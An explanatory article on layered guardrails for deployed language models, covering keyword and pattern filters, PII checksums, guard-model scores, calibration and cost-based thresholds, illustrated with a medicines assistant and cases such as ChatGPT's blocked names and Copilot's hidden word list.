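# Layered guardrails for foundation models: keyword filters, thresholds, human review and adaptation to the field of use

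## What guardrails are and where they sit in a deployed system

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and suited to many uses. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. The most familiar examples are the language models in chat assistants, search engines and software tools. The same model may run a bank's help desk and a children's homework app, and what suits the first will often be wrong for the second. Companies that deploy a model therefore add guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the model's training that can allow, change, block or escalate an input, an output or an action. It applies a policy, which is a written statement of what that deployment allows and forbids.

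*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. This definition covers both detection and enforcement. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) formalizes detection. An input guardrail maps a user's query x to a probability that x is safe, and an output guardrail maps a pair (x, y) to a probability that y is a safe response to x. The output guardrail needs the query because a reply such as "about ten" is innocuous on its own but not as an answer to a question about dangerous doses.

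### Training, prompts and guardrails

Developers also use safety training to adjust the model itself, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This makes bad answers less likely but adds no separate step that can stop one. A deploying company can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation. System prompts are cheap and easy to change. When it introduced its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, Microsoft described them as useful but not enforceable, because the instructions are in the same stream of text as the user's words, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's additions. A guardrail runs as a separate program and can withhold any answer the model produces.

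The system around a model can affect how it answers. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 30 questions about suicide, asking each question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that developers use to build their own products. On the questions that clinicians had rated very high in risk, 24.8% of the API responses answered directly, compared with 4.6% of the app responses. On high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. Gemini was an exception, giving slightly more direct answers in the app overall. The API calls carried no system prompt, while the apps may add hidden instructions as well as moderation, so the gap reflects everything added around the model and cannot be attributed to guardrails alone.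 The result still supports the view in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) that safety depends at least as much on the system as on the model.

A trained model sometimes recognises a risk that a separate guardrail misses. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe Ash, a mental-health assistant made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Ash's model is trained to offer crisis resources. An independent classifier also checks the user's text, without access to the model's output, and displays a crisis banner when it detects risk. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When later messages contained only the code, the classifier did not detect the risk, but the model recognised the meaning.

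### One question, three possible askers

Consider a public assistant that answers questions about medicines. Someone types: "My toddler swallowed some of my tablets, how many are dangerous?"

The most likely sender is a frightened parent. *Accidental Ingestion of Extended-Release Guanfacine in a Toddler*, a hospital case report, lists such exploratory swallowing among the more common poisoning cases in children's emergency care, often between the ages of two and five. It also lists painkillers among the five things that under-fives most often swallowed in 2020. Prompt contact with a poison centre improves outcomes, according to *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, so an assistant that only refuses may delay the child's treatment. But a nurse on a telephone line could send the same message, repeating a caller's question, and would want a toxic dose per kilogram of body weight. A person at risk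 of suicide could also send it, having learned that the assistant will state a toxic dose for a child but responds with a helpline when users ask about themselves.

Those eleven words give no way to tell the three apart. François and colleagues note that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time. A claimed profession helps only a little. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, gives the example of a user who claims to be a doctor and asks about maximum doses. The claim makes the request more plausible, but Claude typically cannot verify it, and people also make such claims to get harmful help.

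Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and choosing the reply that is best across all of them. The model should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the possible harm is so great. It can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage. Anthropic wrote this for a model, but it applies equally to a guardrail that receives only the same text from each sender and so has no basis for treating them differently. For the tablets, the best single reply is probably to tell the sender to ring a poison centre or the emergency services now, with the packet in hand, and to leave out any number of tablets. That serves the parent and gives the person at risk no figure to use, but it gives the nurse less than she needs.

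### The path of a message

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, divides the route of a message into five stages: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Vendors divide the route differently. Microsoft's Foundry platform has four points at which a guardrail can intervene, and the Agent Control Specification has eight, including the start and end of an agent's session. An agent is a model that acts through software tools.

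**User input.** The first checks run before the model answers. They can look for listed words, personal data, signs of self-harm, forbidden topics, or a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get the model to break its rules. If they find nothing, the system lets the message through. Otherwise, it can redact part of the message, such as the child's name, by substituting a neutral tag. It can also block the message or give a fixed answer, here perhaps the number of the poison centre. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a service that runs all input policies in parallel to save time and returns a message the customer wrote beforehand if any of them intervenes. Input checks cannot catch a bad answer to a proper question, such as the one about the toddler.

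**Retrieved documents.** Many assistants fetch passages from a collection of documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A guardrail can filter these passages before the model receives them. In the medicines assistant, it could remove a leaflet for the wrong drug, or an adult dosing table when the patient is two years old. Guardrails such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields also look for document attacks, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page, email or file.

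**Model output.** A check at this stage can compare the draft answer with the question, the policy and the retrieved leaflet. AWS's service either replaces an offending response with the prepared message or masks the sensitive part. Guardrails AI, a software package in the survey by Dong and colleagues, can respond to an error by writing a corrective prompt, getting a new answer from the model and checking that answer too. If the draft gave a number of tablets, the second attempt might leave it out and keep the advice to call, though the parent would wait a little longer for the answer.

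Some assistants can act through tool calls, for instance by opening a patient record or sending a message to an on-call pharmacist. A guardrail at this point can inspect the tool's name and the details the model has filled in, then whatever the tool returns. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets a check reject a call with an explanation or stop the whole run. Escalation means passing a case to a stronger check or to a person instead of deciding it at once. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends it for sensitive actions, with the run paused until a person or a policy approves or rejects the step. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces that of the underlying model, which can leave unintended gaps. If the agent's guardrail has no control for violent content at tool calls, Foundry won't scan the calls for it, however strict the model's setting.

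After a conversation ends, a company can review it by searching its logs, following up users' reports and having staff read what the automatic checks flagged. This is too late to help the toddler in this example, but the company can still correct the rule for similar cases. A review can also cover the whole conversation, which matters because, as OpenAI observes of its own products, signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. A guardrail can also run in log-only form from the start, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls detect mode. The check records what it would have caught but takes no action, so a customer can study its errors before letting it block anyone.

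### The kinds of check

The simplest guardrail is a keyword filter, a rule that acts when text matches a listed word, phrase or pattern. A guard model is a separate classifier or language model that checks whether text or an action breaks a policy. Many guard models return a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and the system responds differently when the score crosses a threshold. A system with two thresholds allows items that score below the lower one, blocks those above the higher one, and sends those in the grey zone between them to a further check. Scores are easiest to use when they are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. Because guard models need more compute than word lists, builders often arrange checks in a cascade, in which a lightweight check runs on everything and a more demanding one runs only on what the first has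 flagged. Human review can be the last stage.

Ready-made tools exist for most of this. *guardscope* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard, a guard model; Presidio, which detects and redacts sensitive data; and LlamaFirewall, which combines a jailbreak detector, a scanner for insecure code, and a check on whether an agent is still pursuing its stated goal. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for defining a sequence of checks around the model call.

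Large deployments use several kinds of guardrail together. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files), blocklists and "other automated systems" for detection. OpenAI also uses reports from users, human review of flagged content, penalties up to account closure, and appeals. It gives no error rates for any of these measures, so the document is evidence that they are used but provides little evidence of how well they work.

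### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A guardrail makes a miss, or false negative, when it lets a harmful item through, and a false alarm, or false positive, when it flags a harmless one. When false alarms lead a system to decline or block legitimate requests, the result is called over-refusal. No general method can eliminate both errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, where a model can generate any text of finite length, an error-free guard (one that stops all violations and nothing else) exists exactly when some algorithm can sort every possible output into permitted and forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on ten exact phrases, but not for some other policies, even precisely worded ones. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in practice, so they have to be counted.

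The two main measures of a guardrail are recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before any check.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its check flags 95% of the harmful messages (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

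| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are right, a precision of 8.7%. More than nine in ten flagged senders did nothing wrong, and if people are to review every flag, somebody must pay for the reading. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*,

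precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Perfect recall would raise the precision only to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. Results on test sets can mislead because, by the same formula, this check would have a precision of 99% on a test where half the items are harmful.

A base rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for some of the things that matter most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. The check above would have a precision of 4.5% at a base rate of 0.05%, and less than 1% at 0.01%. The rate is higher when counting users instead of messages, since 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs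 of suicidal planning or intent, three times the share of messages. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can noticeably shift the figures. It compares detecting them to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they are mixed in with the messages that passed. In the table, 50 missed messages are among 989,060 that passed. Stamatis and colleagues looked for misses by running a second detector, a language model acting as judge, over 20,000 of Ash's real conversations. Clinicians read the 344 conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. In 77 of those 80, the conversational model had offered crisis resources anyway. Clinicians did not read the conversations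 that neither detector flagged, so the true number of misses may be higher.

Even the labels behind such counts are partly a matter of opinion. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate whether its models' responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

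## Keyword, pattern and list filters

Keyword filters rely on checks that require no judgment. A program can check whether a reply contains the word "overdose", even when clinicians may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. All the judgment goes into writing the list, which a short program then applies identically to every message, including messages the list's author did not anticipate.

### From text to match

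The program first normalises the text, or converts it to a standard form. It changes capitals to lower case, reduces repeated spaces to one, and gives each character a single encoding (the letter é, for instance, has two valid ones). This step can cause errors, because once everything is in lower case, an entry for AIDS, the illness, will match a question about hearing aids.

Next the program splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, and compares them with the list. It can look for exact terms, either anywhere in the text or only as whole words. It can also use a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as every number followed by "mg". Or it can compare hashes. A hash function always turns the same word into the same fixed-length code, so a company can put a list of codes in its software without including the words themselves.

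| Rule | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| The letters "meth" anywhere | "meth", "methotrexate", "something" | "amphetamine" |
| "meth" as a whole word | "meth" | "methotrexate", "something" |
| Digits, an optional space, then "mg" | "500mg", "20 mg" | "half a gram" |
| The hash of "methadone" | "methadone" | "methadon" |

When a rule matches, the program blocks, masks, replies or escalates, as the policy directs.

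Most such lists are blocklists, which stop the items on them and let everything else pass. An allowlist lets only listed items pass. Both go wrong when they are out of date. If the medicines assistant has a blocklist of withdrawn drugs, it will discuss a drug withdrawn this morning until someone adds the name. If it has an allowlist of drugs whose leaflets a pharmacist has checked, it will refuse to discuss a drug licensed this morning, which is annoying but safer. Allowlists work when the permitted items are few enough to write down, as with approved websites or the commands an agent may run. They don't work for questions about medicines, because there are too many acceptable questions to list.

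### Matching thousands of terms in one pass

A list of drug names, including all their brands, can easily contain 10,000 entries. Searching for each entry separately means going over every message 10,000 times. Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, described a method that searches for all the entries in one pass over the message.

Before scanning any text, the program merges the keywords into a tree of letters, in which words with the same beginning share a branch. It then reads the text letter by letter, using its position in the tree to track the longest run of letters, ending at the current one, that could start a keyword. If the next letter does not continue the branch, the program follows a precomputed link to the next-longest run that could start a keyword, without ever going back in the text.

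The paper's example searches the word "ushers" for the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers":

| Letter read | u | s | h | e | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the tree | none | s | sh | she | her | hers |
| Keywords found | | | | she, he | | hers |

When the program reads the letter "r", it has already matched "she", but no keyword begins with "sher", so it drops the "s", moves to "he", and continues to "her". Aho and Corasick prove that a text of *n* characters needs fewer than 2*n* such moves, so a message of 300 characters takes fewer than 600, whether the list has ten terms or ten thousand. A longer list increases only the preparation time and the memory needed. The method made the library search program for which they developed it five to ten times as fast.

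The example also shows a hazard of matching letters wherever they occur, since the algorithm finds "she" in the unrelated word "ushers". To match only whole words, the program must also check the characters on either side of each match.

### Patterns and checksums for personal data

Card numbers and patient numbers are too numerous to list, but they have a fixed form that a pattern can describe. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* describes how the Presidio tool detects each type of personal data it covers. For a payment card, Presidio looks for 12 to 19 digits and then applies a checksum, a calculation that valid numbers satisfy. For a British NHS number, it looks for ten digits, applies a checksum and considers nearby words that suggest what the number is. US Social Security numbers have no checksum, so Presidio relies on the nine-digit pattern and nearby words. US passport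 numbers also have nine digits, so only the nearby words can help tell the two apart.

These steps usually run in a set order. PDF Tools, a software vendor, documents recognizers that first find candidates with a regular expression, then check their format, test the checksum and raise the confidence score if relevant words appear nearby. If the checksum fails, the recognizer either rejects the candidate or lowers its score, depending on the settings.

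Most card numbers use a checksum that Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised in 1954 to catch typing errors. To check a number, software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number is valid if the total is a multiple of ten. For example, payment companies use 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which makes 22. The other eight digits add 8, for a total of 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

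For any given string of preceding digits, only one of the ten possible final digits passes the Luhn test, so the test removes about 90% of arbitrary numbers. Suppose that 100 messages contain real card numbers and 10,000 contain other numbers of the same length, such as parcel references. A pattern that only counts digits flags all 10,100, so its precision is about 1%. Adding the Luhn test leaves about 1,000 of the other numbers and raises precision to about 9%. Because that is still poor, the tools also look at nearby words. The rule in Microsoft's Purview data-protection service, described in *Credit card number*, requires a number to pass the Luhn test and exempts the reserved numbers that banks use for testing.

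The checksum lowers recall. It detects every single-digit error, so a card number with one mistyped digit fails the test, and a filter that ignores every failed candidate will leave the fifteen correct digits in the log. If the purpose is to keep personal data out of storage, it is probably wiser to lower a failed candidate's score than to discard it.

### What fixed rules do well

List filters add almost no delay, even to long messages, and the same text gives the same result every time. They are also easy to audit. A pharmacist with no training in machine learning can read the medicines assistant's list, object to an entry and see which rule stopped a given message. An engineer can fix a faulty entry in minutes by deleting a line, whereas changing a trained classifier's behaviour usually means collecting examples and testing a new version.

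These advantages matter most when a filter can identify its target by form alone, as with identity numbers and secrets such as access keys. Many access keys for Amazon's cloud services begin with the letters AKIA, so a pattern can catch one before a model repeats it to a stranger. Filters also work well for product names. If a manufacturer recalls a brand of children's syrup, a rule can attach the recall notice to every answer that mentions the brand.

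### The same rules on the medicines assistant

Suppose the public assistant blocks any message containing "meth", "overdose" or "lethal dose", even inside a longer word. A parent who types "my toddler swallowed something" gets no answer, because "something" contains "meth". A patient who asks about methotrexate, a common treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, gets no answer either. AOL's profanity filter made the same mistake in April 1996, when it prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because four letters in the town's name spell an obscenity. Matching only whole words prevents these errors, but the list then needs separate entries for "overdoses" and "overdosed".

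Matching only whole words doesn't prevent false alarms when someone quotes a listed word or uses it out of concern. A filter for "overdose" matches both "The leaflet says to get help after an overdose. Does one extra tablet count?" and "My son has taken an overdose, what do I do?" A person planning self-harm might use the same word, and the filter would treat all three messages alike. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does after a match. Blocking the message turns away a parent in an emergency, while showing the poison centre's number and continuing the conversation helps the parent and only adds a line of text for the person asking about the leaflet.

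The filter also misses the question from the first section, "My toddler swallowed some of my tablets, how many are dangerous?", because none of its words is on the list. Adding "dangerous" would catch it, but would also catch people asking whether grapefruit juice is dangerous with their heart pills. An entry for the drug name "paracetamol" misses the common misspelling "paracetemol", the American name "acetaminophen" and brands such as Panadol. The assistant's owners can add these one at a time, but people will keep finding new ways to describe the same tablet.

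Words also change their meaning. "Lean" has become slang for a drink made with codeine cough syrup, and a filter that blocks the word for that reason would also stop a diabetic from asking how to stay lean. Other entries become obsolete. A block on a recalled syrup should end when the recall ends, but if nobody recorded why it was added, the next engineer has good reason to keep it, so lists tend to grow.

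### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, it began an answer, deleted the text and displayed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that this and other names did not cause the error in OpenAI's API. That points to a hard-coded filter on the public app's output, outside the model.

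OpenAI first suggested that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy. The company later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed the repair. Users had asked about the block on Reddit on 26 November and it was gone about a week later, so most of the delay probably came from noticing and investigating the fault. Five other names still ended the chat when Ars Technica published its article, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* also reported that several names remained blocked after the repair.

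The first entry was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he was the person who had reported the bribes. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. In Ars Technica, Benj Edwards inferred that complaints about invented facts explained the other names too. The evidence for that is mixed. One of the five, the law professor Jonathan Turley, had publicly complained of false claims about himself, but he said that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue, was not on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the explanation speculation. Edwards replied that the filter was known to have originated in the Hood settlement. He may well be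 right about Hood, but the reasons for the other entries are still guesswork.

The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI answered that it could filter prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb's *AI hallucinations*, on a later complaint, adds that the false information remains in the system behind such a block. noyb is a party to both disputes, but its account fits the way output filters work, because they hide a statement without changing the model.

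A name is also a poor way to identify a person. Other people may share it, as in Ars Technica's example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The rule could also have missed its target. Some users guessed, without evidence, that it was meant for David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild".

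### Copilot's hidden list

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests code as the user types. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found a list of 1,170 blocked words in Copilot, stored as hashes. The list applied to both users' text and Copilot's suggestions. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Any of these might appear in an offensive sentence, but several are also needed in ordinary code, such as a program that sorts election results by party.

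Programmers ran into similar trouble with more ordinary words. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, users reported that Copilot's suggestions stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex". One worked on software for the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories. Someone writing a dose calculator for the medicines assistant would have the same problem when adding a field for the patient's sex. In a later exchange elsewhere, a user reproduced the failure in Copilot's automatic completion, while its chat feature seemed unaffected. We can't tell from these reports how often the problem occurred, or whether it was caused by the list that Dolan-Gavitt found or a later one.

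ChatGPT displayed an error, but Copilot's suggestions stopped without any message. The forum's users called this behaviour undocumented, and a programmer might waste an afternoon looking for a fault in the network or the editor. A brief notice that a content rule had blocked the suggestions would have prevented that search and helped users send GitHub better reports of false alarms.

### A word list applied to the web

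Before chat assistants became common, developers used blocklists to clean training text. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of web pages from April 2019 that Google researchers assembled to train language models. One of their filters removed every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection with and without that filter and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

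The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which contained 21% of the text, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. This is expected of a rule that discards a whole document for a single listed word, because a longer document has more chances to contain one. A live filter that checks a whole conversation at once is similarly biased against long conversations.

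Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. The researchers read a small sample of removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual.

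The differences between dialects were even larger. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category. The dialect labels are estimates from a statistical model trained on tweets, which are not much like web pages. Even so, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seven to one. The list may contribute to the gap by including words that some speakers use as insults and others use in a friendly way.

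This filter screened training data rather than live traffic, so its removal rates can't predict how often a chat assistant would block speakers of these dialects. The harm is also different. A model that has learned from little African American English works less well for the people who speak it, and they have no blocked message to complain about. The list was first used to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where a false alarm removed one suggestion. In C4, the same entry could remove a medical article. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all when building collections of web text.

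### When to use a list

Chinese standards require providers to keep a keyword library. Where a list is optional, it is suitable when the form of the text is enough to make the decision, as with an access key or a recalled product. It can also work for vaguer matters if the action is mild enough that false alarms do little harm. A list is unsuitable for blocking when the decision depends on what the sender means, as it does for most questions about doses.

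List maintainers can avoid much of the trouble described above by recording a reason, an owner and a review date for each entry, and by running new entries in log-only mode first. For the question about the toddler, a sensible rule would look for a word for a small child near "swallowed" or "ate" and immediately display the poison centre's number. A check that uses the whole sentence should determine whether to say anything about the number of tablets.

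## Harm scores and the thresholds that turn them into decisions

A check that uses the whole sentence is usually a guard model, which returns a score instead of a word match. Someone then has to choose the threshold for that score. A company that doesn't choose one gets the vendor's default, which may be no filter at all.

### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. Layers of learned arithmetic combine these into a single number for each category of harm. This number, the logit, can be positive or negative, and a fixed function squeezes the logit *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

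score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. Developers train the classifier on many messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting its parameters until the harmful ones tend to score higher.

Guard models built from language models, such as Llama Guard, receive a prompt containing the policy and the message, and answer "safe" or "unsafe". A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes anything, so the software can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Other builders have the model write a number. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) does this in one of its prompts, where the model must give a verdict, a category and a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. The model writes that confidence as ordinary text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that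 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

### Probability and severity

Vendors use the word "score" for two quantities, how likely a text is to be harmful and how much harm it could do. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, contrasts "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe.

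According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the company's Azure AI Content Safety service gives a text a severity level from 0 to 7 for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The level indicates how serious the consequences of showing the text would be, so dividing it by 7 would give a number between 0 and 1 but not a probability. Customers can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels. In its Foundry platform, Microsoft names four levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default, Microsoft blocks prompts and answers that reach medium in any of the four categories.

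The definitions suit the medicines assistant fairly well. Microsoft classes first-aid tips and descriptions of accidental self-harm as safe. Its example for the low level is a plea for advice from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, and requests for instructions count as medium or high. The default therefore lets the plea through and blocks the request for instructions, which seems right. The question about the toddler would presumably count as safe, and Foundry doesn't block safe content at any setting. The scale rates the words of the question, which are innocuous, so the assistant's owners can't use it to act on a small chance that the sender is at risk.

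Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores on its cloud platform, one for the probability of harm and one for its severity. Each runs from 0 to 1 and is sorted into negligible, low, medium and high. In one sample output, a blocked reply has a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and medical discussions that mention violence as an example of low probability with high severity.

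| Service | What can trigger a block | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | Medium and above |
| Gemini API | Probability | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability alone, or either probability or severity | Documentation conflicts |

A developer who moves an app from Foundry to the Gemini API without changing the settings goes from a medium filter to none, apart from protections Google never turns off, such as those for child safety. Google's stated reason for this default is that the model itself is safe.

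The documentation is not always reliable. Google's cloud guide gives the default threshold as "off" in one place and "medium and above" in another. It also lists severity as the default method, while Google's *SafetySetting*, an older reference page, lists probability. Microsoft's low threshold flags the most content, and *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"* correctly calls it the strictest, but another Microsoft page calls it the least restrictive. Developers should set every value explicitly and send test messages to check how the filter behaves.

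### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose that a score *p* is calibrated, that the system can only block or allow, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

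*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a harmful message is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a harmful message is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the system should block a message even when it is 97% likely to be harmless.

In the question about the toddler, a miss is giving a number of tablets to a person at risk of suicide, and a false alarm is withholding the number from a parent or nurse. The miss counts as 50 units of harm and the false alarm as 1. Suppose the guard model gives the message a calibrated score of 0.03, which means that 30 of every 1,000 people who send messages with that score are at risk. Giving the number to all 1,000 would cause 30 × 50 = 1,500 units of harm and withholding it would cause 970, so the assistant should withhold it. At a score of 0.01, giving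 the number would cause 500 units and withholding it 990, so the assistant should answer in full.

The result depends on what the parent gets instead. Withholding the number does little harm if the assistant still tells the parent to ring the poison centre, but a bare refusal could delay the child's treatment. If that raises the harm of a false alarm to 10 units, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 0.17, and the message with a score of 0.03 should go through. Milder actions justify lower thresholds. If showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does a tenth of a unit of harm, and failing to show it to someone who does need it does 50 units, the assistant should show it at any score above about 0.002. A system can therefore use a single score to trigger several actions at different thresholds, or send scores between two thresholds for a further check.

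A more severe harm has a higher C_FN, the penalty for a miss, and therefore a lower threshold. A harm ten times as bad as the one above has a C_FN of 500 and a threshold of 0.002. Google's option to block on either score is a crude version of this, because it blocks a reply with high severity even when the harm is improbable.

A calibrated score already accounts for the base rate, so the formula leaves it out. The figure of 50 is harder to justify. Nobody has measured how many inconvenienced parents are as bad as one overdose, so the assistant's owners have to make a moral judgement and write it down. Even if they avoid the subject, any threshold *t* they use implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats the two as equally bad, and setting it at 0.9 treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss.

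### What poor calibration does

A threshold of 0.02 is right only if about 2% of the messages scored 0.02 are harmful. Developers often train and test guard models on collections in which half the items are harmful. A model calibrated on such a collection will greatly overestimate the risk in live traffic where only 1 message in 1,000 is harmful. If nothing else differs, the odds of harm at any given score fall by a factor of 999. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 on the test set but 19 to 999 in live traffic, a probability just under 0.02. The owners should therefore set the threshold on the raw score at about 0.95. If they enter 0.02 because the formula gave that figure, the assistant will block messages with as little as a 1 in 49,000 chance of being harmful.

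Overconfidence, in which scores lie too close to 0 or 1, can cause the opposite error. Suppose that 5% of the messages scored 0.01 are in fact harmful. Out of 1,000 such messages, allowing the 50 harmful ones causes a loss of 50 units each, or 2,500 in total. Blocking all 1,000 causes a loss of only 950, one unit for each harmless message, but a threshold of 0.02 allows them all.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tend to be overconfident. The models were also markedly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks, and results varied with the model that had written the answers. A threshold set using ordinary messages may therefore fail when someone is trying to get past it.

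A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. Liu and colleagues found that this helped, and they recommend contextual calibration when there is no labelled data. That method estimates a model's bias from an input with no content and corrects for it. Temperature scaling can make the scores suit a threshold based on how bad each type of error is, but it doesn't change the order of the messages, so a harmless message that scored higher than a harmful one still will.

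Developers usually summarise calibration as the average gap between scores and observed frequencies of harm, weighted by the number of messages. This average is almost useless for rare harms. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a guard model that scores every message 0 has an average gap of only 0.001. The owners need to know the gap near their threshold, where there may be few labelled examples.

### Setting a threshold from labelled messages

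A team starts in log-only mode, recording scores without blocking messages. Microsoft lets customers turn off blocking for a severity level and still get annotations for it. Google's BLOCK_NONE setting also returns ratings without blocking, whereas OFF returns no ratings. People who know the policy then label a sample of the messages, and the team counts how many of them each possible threshold would have caught.

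The invented figures below describe one day on the medicines assistant, with 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful. The scores are calibrated. The last column adds 50 units for each miss and 1 for each false alarm.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 420 | 180 | 42% | 29,180 |
| 0.1 | 660 | 1,140 | 66% | 18,140 |
| 0.02 | 840 | 5,460 | 84% | 13,460 |
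| 0.005 | 920 | 13,380 | 92% | 17,380 |

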